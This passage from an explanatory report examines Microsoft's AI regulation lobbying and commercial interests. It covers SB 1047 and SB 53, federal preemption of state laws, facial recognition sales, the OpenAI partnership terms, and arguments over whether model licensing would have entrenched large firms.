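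That is close to the opposite of the licences for model developers that Smith proposed in May 2023. Microsoft may have changed its mind, since much of this lobbying took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made the risks of general-purpose models a public issue. The final act put duties on developers of these models anyway, with heavier duties for the most capable models. In 2025 Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, which Meta refused to sign. Signing showed a willingness to cooperate, but the act would have bound Microsoft even if it had not signed.

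### California

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill with duties much like those Microsoft had proposed for frontier models, but no licensing requirement. It would have made developers test their most expensive models for the ability to help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and would have legally protected employees who reported dangers.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft opposed the bill. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), a CalMatters article published in Local News Matters, groups Microsoft's letter to legislators with those of Meta and Google as part of the industry's opposition. It quotes hostile passages from the other two letters but none from Microsoft's. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (June 2025), from the AI newsletter Obsolete, reports that Microsoft did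 not formally oppose the bill but preferred a national law. Both accounts can be true, since a company can send legislators a letter of concerns without registering as an opponent.

Even on the milder account, Microsoft did not support a state bill, SB 1047, that required less than the company had told the US Senate it would accept. Congress was not close to passing national rules, though a company that sells everywhere can reasonably prefer them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that companies in the industry often tell state legislators to leave regulation to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act. He was not referring to Microsoft in particular. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

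Microsoft had a more particular interest in the bill's employee protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. CalMatters found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their letters.

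The next year Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, drew a formal letter of opposition from the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association that lists Microsoft among its members. The letter of 21 August made several objections that are difficult to square with what Microsoft had requested in 2023:

- The bill regulated large foundation models as such, when it should have dealt with high-risk uses.
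- Its requirement for outside audits from 2030 was premature, because auditors had no agreed standards. Companies should use internal assessments and NIST's framework instead.
- Its duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, was vague and unworkable.

Some of these complaints are about drafting, and a company could want incident reports but dislike this version. The association pointed out that developers would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. Its first objection goes beyond drafting, because Microsoft's own 2023 blueprint had singled out the most capable foundation models for licensing.

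Microsoft belonged to the association, which fought the bill on its members' behalf, but the letter is not a statement by Microsoft. The association has about 40 members, including OpenAI, and an association's position can be a compromise that few of its members would have written themselves. California enacted SB 53 that September, without the audits.

### Preemption of state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill did not replace the state laws with a federal one, although such preemption usually does. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI risked losing federal broadband money.

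Microsoft had not asked for this in its own name. Earlier that year the Trump administration had invited comments for its AI Action Plan, and Obsolete compared the replies. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention the subject. Microsoft was also not a member of TechNet, a trade group that had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models.

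In June, however, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, which summarizes that report, attributes the lobbying to INCOMPAS, a trade association, and says none of the four companies would comment. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* says Chip Pickering, the association's chief executive and a former congressman, lobbied on its members' behalf. These articles and Obsolete's all rely on the Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate one another. The report links Microsoft to the campaign through its membership in INCOMPAS, and because Microsoft would not comment, its own position is unconfirmed.

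Obsolete also quoted two unnamed people involved in the fight. A consultant to groups opposing the ban called the lobbying by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "pretty tame" compared with that of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. A lobbyist said that the large companies all wanted the ban but avoided asking for it directly because it might look greedy. If the lobbyist was right, Microsoft's own submission would be a poor guide to its aims, but an anonymous remark about the whole industry is weak evidence about Microsoft.

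Pickering argued that the ban would prevent conflicting rules across the states. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington had predicted such an argument in 2019. He said technology companies were backing weak state laws so they could later complain to Congress about a patchwork and ask for "something even weaker". The trade association did make that complaint in 2025. But Narayan assumed the companies were following a plan, and Microsoft could have reached the same position simply because the states had begun to write laws it had not helped draft.

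On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which its supporters had by then cut to five years. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported the next day that the industry was expected to keep lobbying.

The idea returned in 2026, paired with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk,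 and so avoid a patchwork of state rules.

The FRONTIER Act overlaps with what Smith requested that October, and it includes two measures that the Business Software Alliance had opposed in California. But a company might support such a bill for its safety rules or for its limits on state law. Support would be stronger evidence that the company wants the safety rules if it also accepted the federal duties without any limit on state law.

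### What lobbying disclosures can show

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent on lobbying, which subjects and bills its lobbyists raised, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to disclose which side it took or how much it spent on each subject. A report could therefore list the AI diffusion rule without showing whether Microsoft wanted to keep the rule, abolish it or, as Smith wanted in 2025, keep its security standards and remove its caps.

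The spending totals also cannot show whether Microsoft privately opposed rules it had praised in public. Microsoft reported roughly $10 million of federal lobbying in 2018 and a similar amount in 2023, although Smith wanted a law on one technology in 2018 and licences for frontier models in 2023. The money also covered taxes, government contracts, immigration and everything else the company raised in Washington. Trade associations file separate reports, which have the same omissions.

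## What Microsoft sold and owned when it spoke

Lobbying reports also leave out what Microsoft stood to gain or lose. What the company was selling at the time and which companies it partly owned are better evidence of that.

### Facial recognition

When Smith asked for laws on facial recognition in December 2018, Microsoft was selling the software through its cloud service, Azure. Compulsory testing would have done Microsoft little harm after its success in the NIST evaluation, which Amazon, its largest rival in cloud computing, had not entered. That summer the ACLU had run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots, and Amazon had disputed the method. In his post, Smith complained, without naming any companies, that academic tests had left out some market leaders and that some sellers dismissed tests by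 advocacy groups. He suggested that companies selling facial recognition over the internet, as Amazon did, should have to give testers a technical connection to it.

However, Microsoft turned down some sales of facial recognition software. At a Stanford University conference in April 2019, Smith said the company had refused to supply a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft expected the software to make more mistakes with women and minorities, because developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. It had also declined to put the software on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a democracy watchdog, rates as not free. It did agree to supply an American prison. Smith did not name the customers or say what the contracts were worth, so outsiders cannot tell how much Microsoft gave up.

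In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund also invested in another seller, the Israeli facial recognition company AnyVision. Press reports then linked AnyVision's software to surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Investigators hired by Microsoft concluded that the software did not power a mass surveillance programme there. Microsoft still sold its stake in March 2020, and said it would stop making minority investments in facial recognition companies because a small shareholder has too little control over how they use the technology.

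On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not until there was a federal law grounded in human rights. IBM and Amazon had announced limits earlier that week. If Microsoft had no police customers, as he said, it was giving up only future sales. The promise did not cover federal agencies, and emails that the ACLU published a few days later showed that Microsoft had tried to sell the software to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

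The June 2022 restrictions affected more of the business. New customers had to apply for access to Microsoft's facial recognition and explain what they wanted it for, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from a photograph. It applied these limits to private companies, which Washington's SB 6280 does not cover.

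### The OpenAI partnership

Microsoft had far more money at stake when it proposed licences for AI models in May 2023. It had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and in 2020 it acquired an exclusive licence to the technology behind OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In the 2023 blueprint, Microsoft described a supercomputer it had built in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. A few pages later, it cited the same site as an example of a datacenter that would need a licence.

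Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreement several times. The table lists the main terms from their announcements. The API lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

| Announcement | Microsoft's financial interest | Azure's role | Microsoft's rights to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion investment | Exclusive cloud provider | Preferred partner for selling new technology |
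| January 2023 | Further investment, $10 billion according to press reports | Exclusive provider for research, products and the API | Use across Microsoft's products |
| January 2025 | Revenue sharing in both directions | First refusal on new computing capacity; API only on Azure | Use in its products until 2030 |
| October 2025 | Stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion | No first refusal, but $250 billion in new Azure purchases; API still only on Azure | Models and products until 2032 |
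| April 2026 | Major shareholder; capped revenue share until 2030 | Primary cloud partner, with products first on Azure; other clouds allowed | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |

The change in January 2025 came on the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build datacenters with SoftBank and Oracle. Over the next fifteen months Microsoft gave up the rest of its exclusive position. In a joint statement with OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's latest funding and partners did not alter the October terms, but the companies amended those terms two months later. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services by then.

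Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would run through 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total cap. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

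Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI did not fall under the looser terms. Its annual filing showed $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). The next quarter brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). More was due, since 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed the $250 billion in Azure purchases that October.

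### Microsoft's own models and Anthropic

Microsoft had built large language models before ChatGPT, including one of 530 billion parameters with the chip company Nvidia in 2021. But by 2023 it depended on OpenAI for the most capable models in its products. The models it developed itself that year, the Phi series, were small. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection, to run a new AI division. The division released a preview of its first large in-house language model, MAI-1, in August 2025. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI made explicit that Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other companies.

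By September 2025 Microsoft had already turned to another supplier, adding models from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to its Copilot assistant for office work that month. In November it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

Microsoft needed OpenAI's technology most in 2023 and had alternatives by late 2025, but it earned more from OpenAI in 2026 than ever before. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI as a customer. A law that held up OpenAI's models in 2023 would have left many of Microsoft's new products without a comparable model. In 2026 Microsoft could have offered customers another lab's model, but such a law would still have put a large part of its AI income at risk.

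### The case that licences would have served Microsoft

Within weeks of the 2023 blueprint, critics argued that large companies wanted licences because smaller competitors could not afford them. Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If security, testing and paperwork came to $10 million, a developer that spent $100 million on training a model would pay a tenth more. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million. A developer with that training budget would pay over ten times as much for the licence as for the model.

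Microsoft wanted licences only for the most advanced models, so it would have exempted Falcon. The objection then depends on how the threshold changes over time. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models follow the same path, a threshold based on fixed capabilities, which Microsoft preferred in the long run, will cover more and cheaper models every year. Regulators could avoid this by raising the threshold as the most advanced models improve, but then models that once seemed dangerous enough to license would no longer need a licence.

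Developers of open source models could not keep a released model inside licensed datacenters, however much money they had. The Verge reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts such models, said licences for training would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Axios (2023) reported similar concerns that open models would be harmed first.

Investors made the same case about startups. In a November report by Stars and Stripes (2023), Garry Tan, who heads the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, said lobbyists for large companies might shape the rules at the expense of small ones. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most people in the industry. Asked to respond, a Microsoft spokesperson pointed to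 Smith's Senate testimony in support of licensing.

Licensed datacenters would have affected Microsoft's sales more directly, because it rents out the kind of infrastructure developers would have had to use. In the blueprint, Microsoft allowed for several vendors and for developers that qualified with their own datacenters. But a large cloud company, unlike a small one, can spread the cost of security and compliance over thousands of customers. Microsoft would have gained mainly from developers other than OpenAI, whose contract already required it to use Azure.

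Economists call this danger regulatory capture. In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies get the government to adopt strict rules that keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any policy against the public interest produced by industry influence, including rules that are too weak. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024, and most worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict ones. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the two said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

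That answer applies to competitors at the frontier but much less to a company adapting a smaller model. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this would raise competitors' costs without raising their own. That explanation fits Microsoft better. Microsoft had almost 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023. It had also offered to help governments define which models would need a licence, which could have let it influence how many competitors the rules covered.

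Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on without real liability. A company would benefit from that even if no competitor left the market. Smith didn't mention private lawsuits in his 2023 testimony, which fits her concern but doesn't prove that he wanted licences as protection from liability.

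### Replies to the critics

The rules would have applied to Microsoft and OpenAI first, starting with OpenAI's next large training run, and to smaller companies only later, if at all. GPT-4 was the leading model in 2023, it ran on Azure, and Microsoft was building it into Bing and Office. A regulator could have delayed the next model by refusing a licence, just as Microsoft was trying to take customers from Google.

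The industry's largest companies also disagreed with one another. Google and IBM told the Biden administration that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios. If licences simply protected established companies, Google should have welcomed them. Both companies had commercial reasons to oppose licensing, since Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and IBM sold smaller models to businesses. Some groups with no AI to sell also wanted licences. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice supported a federal scheme like the one in the Senate framework, according to the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

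The critics had interests as well. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that the rules might have covered, and Hugging Face depends on open models. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere. A year after Casado's criticism, the founders of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, used the joint post with Smith and Nadella to ask lawmakers to avoid new barriers to business.

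On the day of his testimony, GeekWire suggested to Smith that only some companies could afford to get licensed. He agreed that the point was critical and said that a regime open to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". He wanted legislators to think about who needs a licence and how onerous licensing should be, but he offered no fee scale, exemption or help for small developers.

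A rule can also be both useful and profitable. Elisha Otis, whose elevator brake Microsoft used as its model, sold elevators. When cities required brakes, he gained, and so did passengers. The same could be true of licensed datacenters if they prevented the theft of dangerous models. Whether they would depends on their security, not on whether Microsoft profits. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) accepts part of Microsoft's case on these grounds. It rejects licences as "impractical and anti-competitive" but supports binding standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

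### Does the timing fit?

Smith stopped mentioning licences, even though Microsoft had more reason to want them in 2025 than in 2023 if its aim was to hold back competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open source model, and Microsoft's exclusive hold on OpenAI was weakening. An American licence requirement would not have applied to a Chinese developer, but it could have kept R1 out of American datacenters. Microsoft instead added R1 to Azure nine days after its release. Cloud companies also earn money from running open models, so they have a commercial reason to protect them.

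Datacenter spending better explains why Smith was quiet about regulation in 2025. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on datacenters in one year and had customers in countries subject to chip caps, so it had more to lose from delay. A new datacenter earns less while a regulator holds up the models it would run. But by this reasoning, Smith should also have stayed quiet in 2026, because the business had kept growing. OpenAI's payments had risen sharply, and in February Microsoft announced a $50 billion investment in AI in the Global South (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Eight months later, Smith called for government checks on frontier models before release.

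Smith's wish to promise foreign customers a steady supply is one commercial motive that fits both years. In June 2026 officials held up models from both labs that Microsoft relied on, and Constantin reported that in September the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the policy looked like a licensing regime without a law behind it. Microsoft had also tightened its own checks by then, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), so written rules would have been less of a burden than in 2023.

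The wish for a steady supply of models explains Smith's complaint in July about incomplete rules. It does not explain why he asked in October for safety brakes and incident reports, which would add duties without making supply steadier. It also fits 2023 poorly, because the U.S. government had not yet interrupted the supply of any model. The closest match from that year is a passage in Smith's testimony about international standards that would let a system judged safe in one country qualify as safe in another, which would benefit an exporter.

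OpenAI's behaviour is also evidence against explaining Microsoft's change of position by its datacenters. Fortune (2025) described Sam Altman's testimony at the May 2025 hearing, where Smith asked for faster permits, as "worlds away" from Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency. OpenAI bought computing power and Microsoft sold it, yet both companies stopped raising the idea of licensing. Both had an interest in rapid growth, however, so a commercial motive remains possible.

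Self-interest could explain Microsoft's position in every year, but it could have explained the opposite position just as easily. Licences would have kept competitors out in 2023, silence avoided costs in 2025, and in 2026 the checks would have fallen mainly on labs whose models Microsoft resells. Yet silence in 2023 would have protected the products built on GPT-4, and a call for licences in 2025 would have protected $80 billion of new datacenters from cheaper competitors. The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asked whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat", and either answer would have fitted what Smith had said. The facial recognition sales that Microsoft refused are harder to explain as self-interest, because its competitors remained free to make them.
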